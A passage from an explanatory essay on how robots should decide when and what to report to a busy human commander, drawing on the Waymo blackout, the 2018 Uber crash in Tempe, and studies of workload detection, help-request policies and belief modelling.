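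Experts have suggested other explanations for the backlog. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that the company had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which could create longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed that some cars were blocking one another, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first.

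Waymo's changes fit the view that its cars were asking too many questions. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context to ask less often, so one message to the fleet can replace many separate questions. Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale.

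San Diego's transit agency cited the December blackout when it objected to Waymo's plans to expand. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), issued in August, approved the expansion and treated the objection as outside the scope of the decision. Commission staff had asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and accepted its answer as responsive, but they made no finding about what went wrong during the blackout.

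The blackout is good evidence that robots can delay action when they stop to ask for an answer, but much weaker evidence that they do so when they only report what they have done. The cars stood still because nobody had replied to their requests. If they had crossed each junction and sent a note saying so, unread notes would have piled up on a screen without blocking an ambulance.

It also does not show that people began to ignore the cars or gave them worse answers. We can't tell how many of the questions were unnecessary, either. Waymo says that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its staff step in.

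### The crash in Tempe

A car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, had the opposite fault. On the evening of 18 March 2018 it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

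| Seconds before impact | What the driving system recorded | What it told the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Nothing |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never expects her to enter the car's path | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Nothing |
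| 1.2 | Predicts a bicycle fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer round it | Nothing |
| 0.2 | Starts a plan to slow down gradually | Sounds an alert |

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 60 feet. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. By design, the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

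Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. This is a reason to delay braking, but a much weaker reason to keep the operator uninformed, since an alert does not make the car brake or swerve. Uber could have delayed the braking and sounded the alert immediately. The operator would then have heard more false alerts and might in time have learned to ignore them.

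An audible alert 1.2 seconds before impact probably wouldn't have saved the pedestrian. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, but she looked up without an alert about one second before impact, so an alert could have gained her a fraction of a second at most. She began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit.

An earlier warning might have helped, because the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. For more than three seconds before it recognised the emergency, the system had been tracking an object close to the car's path that it could not classify consistently. It could have reported that uncertainty, much as level 3 of the SAT model recommends. But a rule that sounds an alert for every object with an unstable label might do so constantly on a city street, and we can't tell from one crash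 how often it would. The system also predicted no danger during those seconds, so a robot that uses EVRI would have stayed silent too.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, so the missing alert shouldn't get most of the blame. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, and its failure to guard against operators growing complacent while watching a machine that usually works. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking. After the crash, Uber made both available again and changed its own system to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

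Both failures support separating routine questions from warnings of immediate danger and giving the warnings priority, but they don't show which error is worse in general. Waymo's cars requested help, and waited for it, in a situation they could often handle. Uber's system relied on its operator to step in during an emergency but alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact. A rule that reduced all messages would have eased the backlog in San Francisco but wouldn't have helped the operator in Tempe.

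The two cases also differ in how busy the person was. Waymo's remote staff had more requests than they could answer. The operator in Tempe had only one car to watch and attention to spare, but she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down at the centre console. A robot that reported less whenever its commander was occupied could have mistaken her absorption in the phone for a heavy workload and kept quiet when she most needed a warning.

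## Can a robot tell when the commander is too busy?

A real robot that reports selectively has to estimate how much harm an interruption would do at that moment. In the route example, we assumed a penalty of either 5 or 40 points.

Much of the disruption comes after the person has dealt with the message, because their memory of the unfinished task fades while their attention is elsewhere and they have to recover it before carrying on. *Souffleur* (2026), which presents a display for people who talk to voice assistants on the move, reviews research showing that people often take many minutes to return to a task after an alert, though they resume faster if they were warned beforehand or something reminds them where they were. People also compensate for interruptions. Interrupted workers finish sooner but with more stress and effort, and most drivers in an on-road study either slowed down or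 adjusted how they engaged with a voice task. A commander's results may therefore look fine even when interruptions are wearing them out.

### Watching what the commander is doing

The most obvious evidence of whether a commander is busy is what the robot can see them doing. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) describes a mobile robot that used its own camera to classify a person as interruptible or not. Its software found the person, estimated their posture and where they were looking, and noted nearby objects such as a phone, a book or a tablet. It based each classification on a short series of these observations.

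The study used a mock factory in which 42 people assembled wooden structures and took breaks, while a robot occasionally came in to ask for help. The robot interrupted some people at random moments and others at moments chosen by either the software or a hidden human. When the moments were chosen, interruptions were fewer and better timed, and people rated the robot as more considerate, but their output didn't improve significantly. Earlier research had found the same for physical tasks, perhaps because people can still see their work and choose when to turn away. Badly timed interruptions have done more harm to work on a screen, so a commander at a console might gain more from good timing than these builders did.

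Visible cues can mislead in an unfamiliar setting. An earlier version of the software had been nearly perfect on recordings made in a kitchen, but in pilot sessions for the factory study it scored 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and its output kept changing while the scene hardly did. Adding posture raised the score to 0.87. People also differ in these judgements. One of the two hidden humans was more reluctant to interrupt than the other, despite similar instructions. The meaning of a cue also depends on the setting. Half the builders used their phones during breaks, so a phone was a fair sign that someone was free, but a search commander holding a phone may be receiving orders from headquarters.

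Counting tasks is no more reliable. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) describes an early simulation in which it took 30 or more attackers to interfere with people's other tasks. When real soldiers moved through a mock town firing soap bullets at each other, fewer than three simultaneous tasks often had the same effect.

### Reading the commander's body

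Bodily signs might reveal workload directly. Researchers estimate it from brain activity, heart-rate variability, skin conductance and pupil size, which a machine can record continuously, unlike answers to the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Dorneich and colleagues built a system for soldiers on foot that measured brain activity with a cap and heart activity with a skin patch, and classified workload as high or low. Each wearer had to calibrate it by doing easy and hard versions of the task. In earlier tests with people on the move, it was right 70–95% of the time.

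If a detector is right 85% of the time and the commander is overloaded for a fifth of the mission, about 41% of its "too busy" readings will be wrong. In 100 checks, it will flag 17 of the 20 overloaded moments, but also 12 of the other 80. This error rate may be tolerable if the robot responds by sending a text instead of speaking, but not if it withholds a warning.

Aygun, Fu and colleagues, in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, relied on the pupil alone. Pupils widen with mental effort, but light affects them far more, so the method first has to remove the effect of light:

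1. The person wears a virtual-reality headset and looks at a black screen for ten seconds. The screen then brightens to white in 18 steps, and the software fits a curve that gives the person's expected pupil size at each brightness.
2. The person practises the task for five minutes while it gets steadily harder. The software subtracts the expected pupil size from the measured one, smooths the difference, squares it and smooths it again. The person's threshold is the average of this signal plus two standard deviations.
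3. During the real task, the software repeats the calculation every 30 seconds and reads workload as high if the signal's peak is above the threshold.

Squaring makes large changes stand out, but it discards their direction, so a pupil much narrower than expected would also count as effort. Aygun and colleagues tested whether the detector helped a team, but they don't report how often it was right.

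Pairs of people worked with two robots on a simulated space station. The people had to mark rock formations on a map as a rover called in their positions. They also had to switch off damaged power tubes so that a robot could repair them. Normally the robots patrolled and reported only which wing had a damaged tube. When either person's workload read high, a robot that found one gave its exact number, waited beside it and kept reminding people, which meant that it could miss new damage elsewhere. Each pair did one ten-minute session with this adaptation and one without:

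| Average per session | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Tubes permanently broken | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Final health of the station | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| Formations marked correctly | 16.6 | 20.2 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. Surprisingly, the robots gave busy people more specific messages and more reminders.

It is less clear that the detector caused the benefit. The robots spent 80% of their time in the adaptive mode, so the detector was not very selective. A robot that always gave the tube's number might have done as well. Aygun and colleagues argue that permanent adaptation would have been worse, because robots that stopped patrolling would have missed damage in other wings, but they tested neither permanent adaptation nor random switching between modes.

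The detector also never registered some people as busy. Of the 16 pairs whose equipment worked, three never crossed their thresholds, even though the task was meant to put them under heavy load. The analysis excluded them because the robots behaved the same way in both of their sessions. The benefit across all potential users would presumably be smaller than the benefit measured in the remaining 13 pairs.

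Adding more sensors may not help a robot tell when its commander is too busy. Researchers who recorded brain, heart and eye measures from 150 people in a simulation of unmanned ground vehicles found that individual measures were reliable but did not reflect a single underlying workload. Some differed between doing one task and doing two, while others differed mainly between types of task. *Online Multimodal Workload Assessment in Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that systems often combine signals from similar sources, so an extra sensor may add less information than it seems to.

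### Learning from past responses

A robot can also learn from how people have responded before. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) combines an estimate of how helpful a person generally is with how busy they are and how often the robot has been asking for help. In a user study, a robot using this model asked for help 1.2 times less often than robots with simpler models, but received more help. A commander's own requests may also show how busy they are, since the soldiers at Fort Benning asked for fewer reports at the fastest pace.

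But responses are ambiguous. A commander who ignores a message may be overloaded, may not have heard it, or may have decided that it didn't matter. A quick answer can also mislead, because people who are willing to help don't always improve the result. In Jiang, Sikka and colleagues' *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2025), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels and could redirect it once per mission. Twenty-five said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Yet after a novice stepped in, the robot didn't cover significantly more area than it did alone. Novices were about as confident as experts, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 against 6.8. A robot that learned only who answers would keep asking people whose help made little difference.

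### Asking when help is likely to pay off

The help-request policy that Jiang and colleagues built with data from that study learns from what happened after people helped. They trained it on 134 simulated missions, with additional interventions generated by a model of the 27 people's behaviour. At each moment, the policy receives a recent history of the robot's movement, the area it has explored and the time since its last alert, together with a map of its immediate surroundings. It makes two predictions, each between 0 and 1:

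- **Autonomous progress** is how well the robot will get on alone. The policy learns this from stretches of the missions in which nobody was guiding the robot.
- **Helpfulness** is how much progress will follow if a person steps in. The policy learns this from the area explored after past interventions.

These predictions don't trigger an alert directly. They help the network learn which features of a situation matter, while another part of it estimates the long-term reward for asking and for carrying on. The robot then takes the better option. If a person responds to an alert and the robot makes progress, the reward is

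1 + 10 ÷ (1 + e^(−area gained))

so a gain of one square metre earns about 8.3 points and a gain of five earns about 10.9. If the person responds and nothing improves, the policy loses one point. The missions can't show what would have followed choices that nobody made, so the training also lowers optimistic estimates for actions that are rare in the data.

In simulations with novice-like help, the robot explored 217 square metres, compared with 190 under the fixed alert rule. A simpler policy, which asked for help whenever predicted autonomous progress was below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness was above 0.2, reached 205. A version trained without the two predictions reached 199. Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 situations with and without human help, and found that help added an average of 7.7 square metres. This comparison is useful because a robot that makes progress after an intervention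 might have freed itself anyway.

They then tested the policy outdoors with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised it for three ten-minute sessions while checking images of objects it had detected. In one session the robot sent no alerts, in another it followed the fixed rule, and in another it used the learned policy:

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
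|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy beat both alternatives on area and workload, but the differences in recovery time and trust were not significant. Multiplying the averages suggests that unproductive alerts fell from about nine per session to about four.

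Workload was highest when the robot said nothing. Participants said they struggled to divide their attention between the robot and the images, and that alerts spared them from constantly checking the robot, especially when the other task was demanding. People still had to supervise a silent robot by watching the screen, so a robot that goes quiet whenever its commander is busy could add to the workload its silence is meant to reduce.

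The alerts in this trial, like the tube numbers on the space station, did part of a job that people would otherwise have had to do themselves. A message about somebody else's job wouldn't reduce their work, so busy people don't necessarily want every message. The robot needs to consider both how busy the commander is and whether the report would save them work.

Jiang and colleagues' policy does not measure busyness directly. It receives no information about the images waiting for the commander, and the penalty for a wasted request is one point whether the person is idle or overloaded. The simulated people in the evaluation answered immediately, which real people often can't do. The lower workload in the trial seems to have come from asking less often and at more useful moments.

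The policy also handles only requests for help. The effect of a request can be measured within seconds by the area explored. News of a blocked stairwell may help only when the commander sends a rescue team another way, and these missions did not record that. Training a robot to report news in the same way would require data on the commander's decisions and on what the commander would have decided without the report.

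### Delaying, bundling and showing quietly

A robot that is unsure how busy its commander is can wait for a natural pause before reporting. *Designing for the Moment* (2026), a study of brief digital health prompts, cites evidence that interruptions feel less disruptive when they arrive at breaks between tasks. Waiting for a break is easier than measuring workload, since the robot may only need to detect that the commander has finished a radio call or closed a window on the console. But the report may no longer be useful by the time the break comes.

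Bundling lets the robot deliver several reports with one interruption. Suppose each interruption carries a penalty of 10 points for lost concentration, plus 2 for each report the commander reads. The penalty is 60 points for five separate reports and 20 for one bundle of five. If the reports arrive a minute apart and each adds a point for every minute it waits, holding them until the last arrives raises the bundle's penalty to 30, still half that of separate reports. But if the first report concerns a route the team is about to take and adds 20 points a minute, its four-minute wait alone adds 80, so the robot should send it immediately and bundle the rest.

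Bundling probably suits news better than questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures the burden that questions place on a user, and counts a message as harder to deal with if it asks several things at once. Each question adds between 1 and 3 units of burden, depending on how hard it is to read and whether it was worth asking. When human judges compared conversations with equal numbers of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the measure 75% of the time.

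Zhang and colleagues also tested limiting the number of questions, which requires no estimate of how busy the user is. They tried eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Limits of one to three questions per task reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. Checking each question against a memory of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand by another 13%. Filtering questions by how much information each would yield did not reduce it, which fits the earlier point that informative and useful are not the same. A commander's robot could work within a similar limit for routine questions, but warnings would have to be exempt, since a danger may appear after the robot has reached its limit.

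The remaining option is to show the report without demanding attention. Dorneich and colleagues tested this with eight volunteers who walked a route outdoors while acting as platoon leaders. They kept running counts of the people their side had sighted, directed three squads and solved sums. In the busy condition, they received 8.7 messages a minute. When the sensors showed high workload, the system turned low-priority radio messages into texts on a handheld computer. Urgent messages still came by radio, after a louder tone than usual.

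In the busy condition, people kept more accurate counts and directed their squads better when they had this help. But they ignored the texts, and their score on questions about the low-priority messages fell from 30% to zero. For these people, showing the messages quietly was much the same as withholding them. Only five people had usable scores, and the questions came at the end of the busy period, before anyone had a lull in which to catch up. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a commander has read a message just because it was displayed.

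The system built by Dorneich and colleagues returned to spoken messages only after workload had dropped and the person had pressed a button to confirm they had read the texts. Otherwise, they might hear a message that depended on a text they hadn't read. Switching with every change in workload could also be confusing. A robot that changes how it reports should therefore do so slowly and make clear what it has been holding back.

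### Guiding attention without dictating it

A robot that can estimate how busy the commander is and how urgent each report is could also decide what the commander looks at next. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) tested this with people who had eight minutes to collect objects from a simulated building using eight robots. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

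In an earlier study, many people sent in more robots than they could handle and then spent the last minute trying to get them out. Crandall and colleagues used data from that study to compute which robots a person should attend to at each stage. Their model predicted that following this advice would raise the score by almost three points.

Twelve new participants then tried three versions of the interface. In one they chose robots themselves, in another the computer highlighted the robots it recommended, and in the third they pressed a "Next" button and the computer chose a robot for them. The scores did not differ significantly, though the average was lowest when the computer chose.

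The prediction failed for two reasons. A computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one of the tasks from 20 seconds to 15. When the computer chose the robot, people also spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than when they chose it themselves, apparently because they had to work out what was going on. With the corrected times, the model's predictions matched the results. But a commander's equipment and habits will keep changing too, and so will the way the advice affects their work.

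Eight of the twelve preferred the highlights, and eight liked the automatic version least, although it lowered their workload. Many were frustrated that it didn't let them pick the robot they wanted. With the highlights, people's choices matched the advice about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% without any advice. Several said the highlights drew their attention to robots they might have missed.

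The study doesn't show that guidance improves results, though twelve people may have been too few to detect a modest gain. It shows how easily a confident calculation can be wrong, and that people can ignore a highlight when it is. The same approach would suit a robot whose calculations suggest that its commander is overloaded. The robot could move routine reports to a side panel, show how many are waiting, and let the commander open them or switch the filter off. If the robot is wrong, the commander can correct it with one click.

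## Can a robot know what the commander already knows?

Telling a busy commander something they already know takes up their attention without informing them. In the route example, the robot should report the blockage unless it is more than about 86% sure that the commander has already heard. To apply that threshold, the robot has to estimate what the commander believes.

The estimate comes from a belief model, the robot's record of what it thinks the commander believes about the situation. Without one, the robot has to rely on a blanket assumption. It will never report anything if it assumes the commander knows everything it knows, and it will repeat news the commander has already heard if it assumes they know only what was in the briefing.

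### Keeping two sets of facts

In a well-known psychological test, a child hears that Sally put a marble in a box and left the room, and that Anne then moved it to a basket. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the box, because Sally still believes the marble is there. Answering correctly takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to people and use them to predict what those people will do.

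To pass the test, a robot has to record where the marble is separately from where Sally thinks it is. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, MindClaw, that does this for a simulated household robot. One table lists where each object is, and another lists where each person thinks it is. When the researchers removed the belief table, the share of tasks the robot completed fell from 14% to zero.

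A search robot could keep one table of what it knows and another of what it thinks the commander knows, starting both from the shared floor plan and the briefing. When it finds the west stairwell blocked, it updates only its own table. It might then need to report the difference between the two.

The robot then has to add what the commander has seen since. In *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2020) assumed that people believe things are where they last saw them until they learn otherwise. Their system tracked people and objects on video and answered questions about where a person thought a particular object was. With four cameras and a dozen or more moving cups, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 39% for choosing at random among similar-looking objects. With a single camera, it was right 94% of the time, against 46%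 for guessing.

These results are encouraging, but the cameras could see both the people and the objects. A robot inside a damaged building usually can't see its commander. If the commander works at a console, the robot can use a log of what the screen displayed, which is easier to interpret than video. But the log won't include what colleagues tell the commander in person.

The robot can't tell from its own records whether its estimate of what the commander knows is wrong. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, distinguish a person's understanding of the task from the machine's estimate of that understanding. Every system in their survey that tried to correct a person's understanding implicitly assumed that the two were the same.

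### Why sending a message is not enough

When a robot models what the commander believes, the easiest assumption is that the commander knows whatever the robot has told them. The household assistant in *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) does this. After it tells a person where an object is, it assumes that the person believes the object is there.

The commander may not know something even after the robot has reported it. Suppose the notice about the stairwell had a 95% chance of reaching the console. If it did, there is an 80% chance that the commander noticed it, and if they noticed it, an 85% chance that they understood which route it meant. The chance that they know is then 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 65%, which is well below the 86% threshold. The robot should therefore repeat the message, which it would never do if it assumed a 100% chance that the commander knows whatever it has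 sent.

It would have been wrong about the busy volunteers in the study by Dorneich and colleagues, who ignored the texts they were sent.

Eye tracking could help a robot tell whether the commander noticed a message. Yuan and colleagues would like to add gaze to the cues their own system uses. Gaze is probably better evidence that a commander doesn't know something than that they do. A commander who never looked at a message can't have read it, though they may have heard the news elsewhere. But people monitoring aircraft missed changes on a screen they were watching, and a commander may similarly look at a message and miss the point.

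People also forget, but the rule used by Yuan and colleagues assumes a belief lasts until something contradicts it. *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* (Andriella, Falcone and Rossi, 2024) describes a method from robot tutoring that tracks a learner's skills and accounts for the time that has passed. The method was more accurate than older ones when people were learning to build electronic circuits.

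A commander's robot could do something similar. Suppose the commander has confirmed the blockage, so the robot puts the chance that they know at 95%, and lowers it by a tenth every ten minutes. After ten minutes the chance is 85.5%, just under the threshold, and a reminder becomes worthwhile if a decision about the route is due. The rate is only an illustration and could differ from fact to fact. A commander might remember a blocked stairwell all day but forget which of four robots has the weak battery.

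Andriella and colleagues also tested a robot that reasoned about what people had seen. At a national fair, 56 visitors played a card-matching game with its help. For some players, the robot used their earlier moves to estimate which cards they had in mind, and referred to those moves when explaining its hints. These players did better and accepted more hints than players whose robot did not do this. The same part of the software produced both the estimates and the explanations, so the explanations may account for part of the benefit.

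A reply gives the robot better evidence of what the commander knows than a display log does. Pressing a button shows that someone dismissed the message, but repeating the key fact ("West stairwell blocked, understood") shows that they took it in. Repeating it takes more effort, so a robot should probably ask for this only when a mistake would be serious.

### Learning from an order

The commander's decisions are evidence too, and cost the commander no extra effort. Suppose the robot gives a 50% chance that the commander saw the notice about route A. A commander who knows about the blockage would order route A only 5% of the time, while one who doesn't know would order it 90% of the time. The robot can use Bayes' rule to update its estimate once it hears the order:

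| | Commander orders A | Commander orders B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this order if they know | 5% | 95% |
| Chance of this order if they don't | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that they know, given the order | about 5% | about 90% |
| What the robot does | Speaks | Stays silent |

For route A, the calculation is (0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.025 ÷ 0.475, or about 5%. The report is now worth about 34 points, compared with the 5 points lost by reading it, and the team has not yet left. For route B, the result is 0.475 ÷ 0.525, or about 90%, which is above the threshold.

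Once the commander has ordered route B, the report has no value for that decision, because the team will avoid the blockage anyway. The 90% matters for later decisions, such as how to bring the team back.

The conclusion is fairly sensitive to one of the guesses. If more than about 15% of commanders who hadn't seen the notice would choose route B anyway, perhaps out of caution, ordering B is no longer enough to reach 86%, and the robot would have a reason to mention the blockage before the return journey.

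A robot can derive these likelihoods from a model of how people choose. Buehler and Weisswange (2020), in *Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation*, assume that people usually pick whichever action seems best given their beliefs, but sometimes don't. The probability of an action is proportional to

e^(τ × value of the action as the person sees it)

where a higher τ means more consistent choices. In the route example, a commander who hasn't seen the notice values A at 92 and B at 80. If they order A 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 for a gap of 12 points. A commander who has seen it values A at 44 and B at 80. That gap is three times as large, so the formula gives odds of 9³, or 729 to 1, in favour of B. By this reckoning, a commander who knows would almost never order A.

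A figure of 5% is safer, because the commander may have a reason that the robot's model leaves out, such as a crew on the way to clear the blockage. Speaking up is still sensible in that case, but the robot shouldn't treat the order as proof that the commander doesn't know about the blockage.

Buehler and Weisswange demonstrate their approach in a small simulated maze. The simulated person is unsure where they are and wrongly thinks a door is open. After they turn right twice, the robot infers that they are probably heading for the door and are right about where the goal is. It therefore tells them only that the door is closed, and they take the longer route. Telling them to turn round would have been less useful, because they wouldn't have known whether they were wrong about the door or the goal.

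In another case, the person has gone the wrong way but is one step from seeing the closed door, so the robot stays silent. The robot can also speak before the person makes a mistake, if it is unsure what they believe and a wrong belief could lead to a very bad action. The same calculation sometimes favours leaving a false belief in place because the truth would send the person on a detour, which raises a question of honesty as well as efficiency.

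Each of these choices is reasonable, but Buehler and Weisswange present them as illustrations and don't measure whether the method helps real people. Their robot could also see everything the person saw and did. A commander might give only one order in ten minutes, which would leave the robot with much less evidence of what the commander knows.

Some evidence suggests that the approach helps people. *Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation* (2021) describes a robot that chooses what to share in the same way, by weighing how relevant a fact is and what its partner probably believes. People who had this help became aware sooner of things they had missed.

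### Telling the commander just enough

A robot's action often looks odd to the commander because the commander's picture of the situation differs from the robot's. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) points out that whether an explanation makes sense depends on the mental state of the person receiving it. For example, a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague. The work treats explanation as model reconciliation, which means telling a person just enough about how their picture differs from the robot's for the robot's plan to make sense.

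Suppose the commander has an outdated floor plan showing three ways to the second floor: the west stairs (two minutes), a service corridor (four minutes) and the east stairs (six minutes). The robot heads for the east stairs, which looks like a mistake. Its map differs from the floor plan in five ways: the west stairwell is blocked, a new wall closes off the service corridor, a storeroom has moved, the reception desk is gone, and a doorway by the east stairs is narrower.

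The robot looks for the smallest set of corrections that would make its route the best one on the commander's plan:

| Corrections to the commander's floor plan | Best route on the corrected plan |
|---|---|
| None | West stairs, two minutes |
| West stairwell blocked | Service corridor, four minutes |
| New wall across the service corridor | West stairs, two minutes |
| Both | East stairs, six minutes |

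None of the five corrections is enough by itself to explain the robot's route, but two of them together are. The robot can say, "West stairwell blocked and service corridor walled off. Taking the east stairs." If it mentioned only the stairwell, the commander would wonder why it hadn't used the corridor.

This avoids the problem of judging facts one at a time, but unlike EVRI, it is meant to make the robot's plan understandable, which doesn't necessarily improve the commander's own decisions. The explanation leaves out the narrow doorway because the doorway doesn't affect the robot's route. If the robot can squeeze through but a stretcher can't, the explanation has left out what may be the most important change on the list.

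The calculation also assumes that the robot knows which floor plan the commander has in mind. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) argue that this is unrealistic for assistive robots, because nobody wants to describe their whole picture of the world to a machine. Their robot, an arm mounted on a wheelchair, waits for a question such as "Why can you not grasp the apple?", which reveals that the person thinks the robot can see an apple and pick it up.

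A language model then compares the question with the robot's records. It checks whether the robot recognises that type of object, whether the action is already possible, whether the robot has located the object, and whether a condition for the action is missing. The robot explains the first mismatch it finds. The person can correct the robot, for instance by saying that a drawer recorded as open is closed.

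In tests on 40 recorded situations, the system correctly explained every case where the robot had failed to find an object and 79% of cases where a condition was missing. Many of its mistakes came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, one kitchen cabinet was listed under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes took it for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the score to 92%. The researchers have not yet run a user study.

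This approach has an advantage for a commander who may know more than the robot, because either one can correct the other. But it starts only when the commander asks a question. A commander who plans to send a team by the west stairs without telling the robot won't ask why the robot isn't using them, and so won't learn that they are blocked.

### Choosing the mismatch that matters

GOMA, the method that Ying and colleagues propose, does not wait for a question. It estimates the person's goal and beliefs, then asks which missing fact would most change what the person does next. For each fact that the robot is sure of, it does the following:

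1. It predicts the person's plan from what they seem to believe now.
2. It adds the fact to those beliefs and predicts the plan again.
3. It measures how far the two plans differ and subtracts a fixed cost for speaking.

The robot sends the message with the highest score, or stays silent if no score is above zero. It handles questions the same way, by calculating how much an answer would change its own plan.

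The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the plans are identical and grows as the fact makes previously unlikely actions likely. Suppose a notice would change the chances that the commander orders A or B from 90% and 10% to 5% and 95%. The divergence is

0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.90) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 2.0

A notice that only moved the chances to 85% and 15% would score about 0.01. So GOMA, like EVRI, ignores facts that barely change the decision.

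Unlike EVRI, the divergence score measures how much a message changes the commander's plan, not how much it improves the plan. If two routes differ by ten seconds, a fact that switches the commander from one to the other can score 2.0, the same as a fact that keeps a team off a collapsing floor. Ying and colleagues use divergence as a stand-in for a message's effect on the whole task, which is hard to estimate. In household tasks, the stakes are similar from one message to the next, so ignoring them may not matter much. In a rescue, the robot would need to weight the score by what is at stake.

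Ying and colleagues tested GOMA in a cooking game and a household simulator. With a simulated person, teams using it finished 45% faster than the person alone in the game and 56% faster in the household. These figures include the assistant's physical help, so they overstate the benefit of its messages. A better comparison is with assistants that did the same work but communicated differently:

| Cooking game | Average total cost |
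|---|---|
| GOMA | 58.1 |
| No communication | 65.1 |
| Updates after every completed step, plus regular questions | 72.0 |

The total combines the steps taken, the messages sent and a penalty for food that went cold. The assistant that reported by a fixed rule did worse on this measure than one that never reported.

Twelve people then tried the household version. One comparison assistant mentioned random objects the person didn't know about, relevant or not. It did slightly better than silence with a simulated partner, because it occasionally said something useful, but no better with real people, because they stopped paying attention to it. The sample is small, but the result shows a weakness of testing on simulated partners, which take in every message. Irrelevant reports also make the belief model less accurate, because the robot will record later messages as known when nobody is listening.

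Participants rated GOMA above the other assistants for helpfulness and useful communication. They also thought GOMA understood their goal and an assistant based on a language model did not, although both used the same method to infer the goal. The language-model assistant mostly talked about its own progress. Participants seem to have judged what the assistants understood by whether the messages were relevant to them.

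### Waiting until a false belief causes trouble

A robot that has spotted a false belief still has to decide when to correct it. MindHelper, a test for household robots by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, rewards waiting. In their main example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot leaves him alone while his mistake doesn't affect what he is doing. When he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot brings it to him from the refrigerator.

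This is sensible in a kitchen. Many false beliefs never matter, people discover other mistakes for themselves, and at worst David spends a few seconds looking in the wrong place. Waiting also gives the robot more evidence about whether he needs help.

Waiting until the task is blocked would often be too late in dangerous work. If the commander wrongly believes that a floor is sound, nothing blocks the task until someone is standing on it. Even with the blocked stairwell, the team loses a lot by finding out on arrival. In the route example, a team that has to turn back scores 20 points, compared with 80 for a team that took route B from the start. Speaking early subtracts 5 points. If the route is certainly blocked, the robot should speak early whenever there is more than about one chance in twelve (5 ÷ 60) that the commander will otherwise send the team that way.

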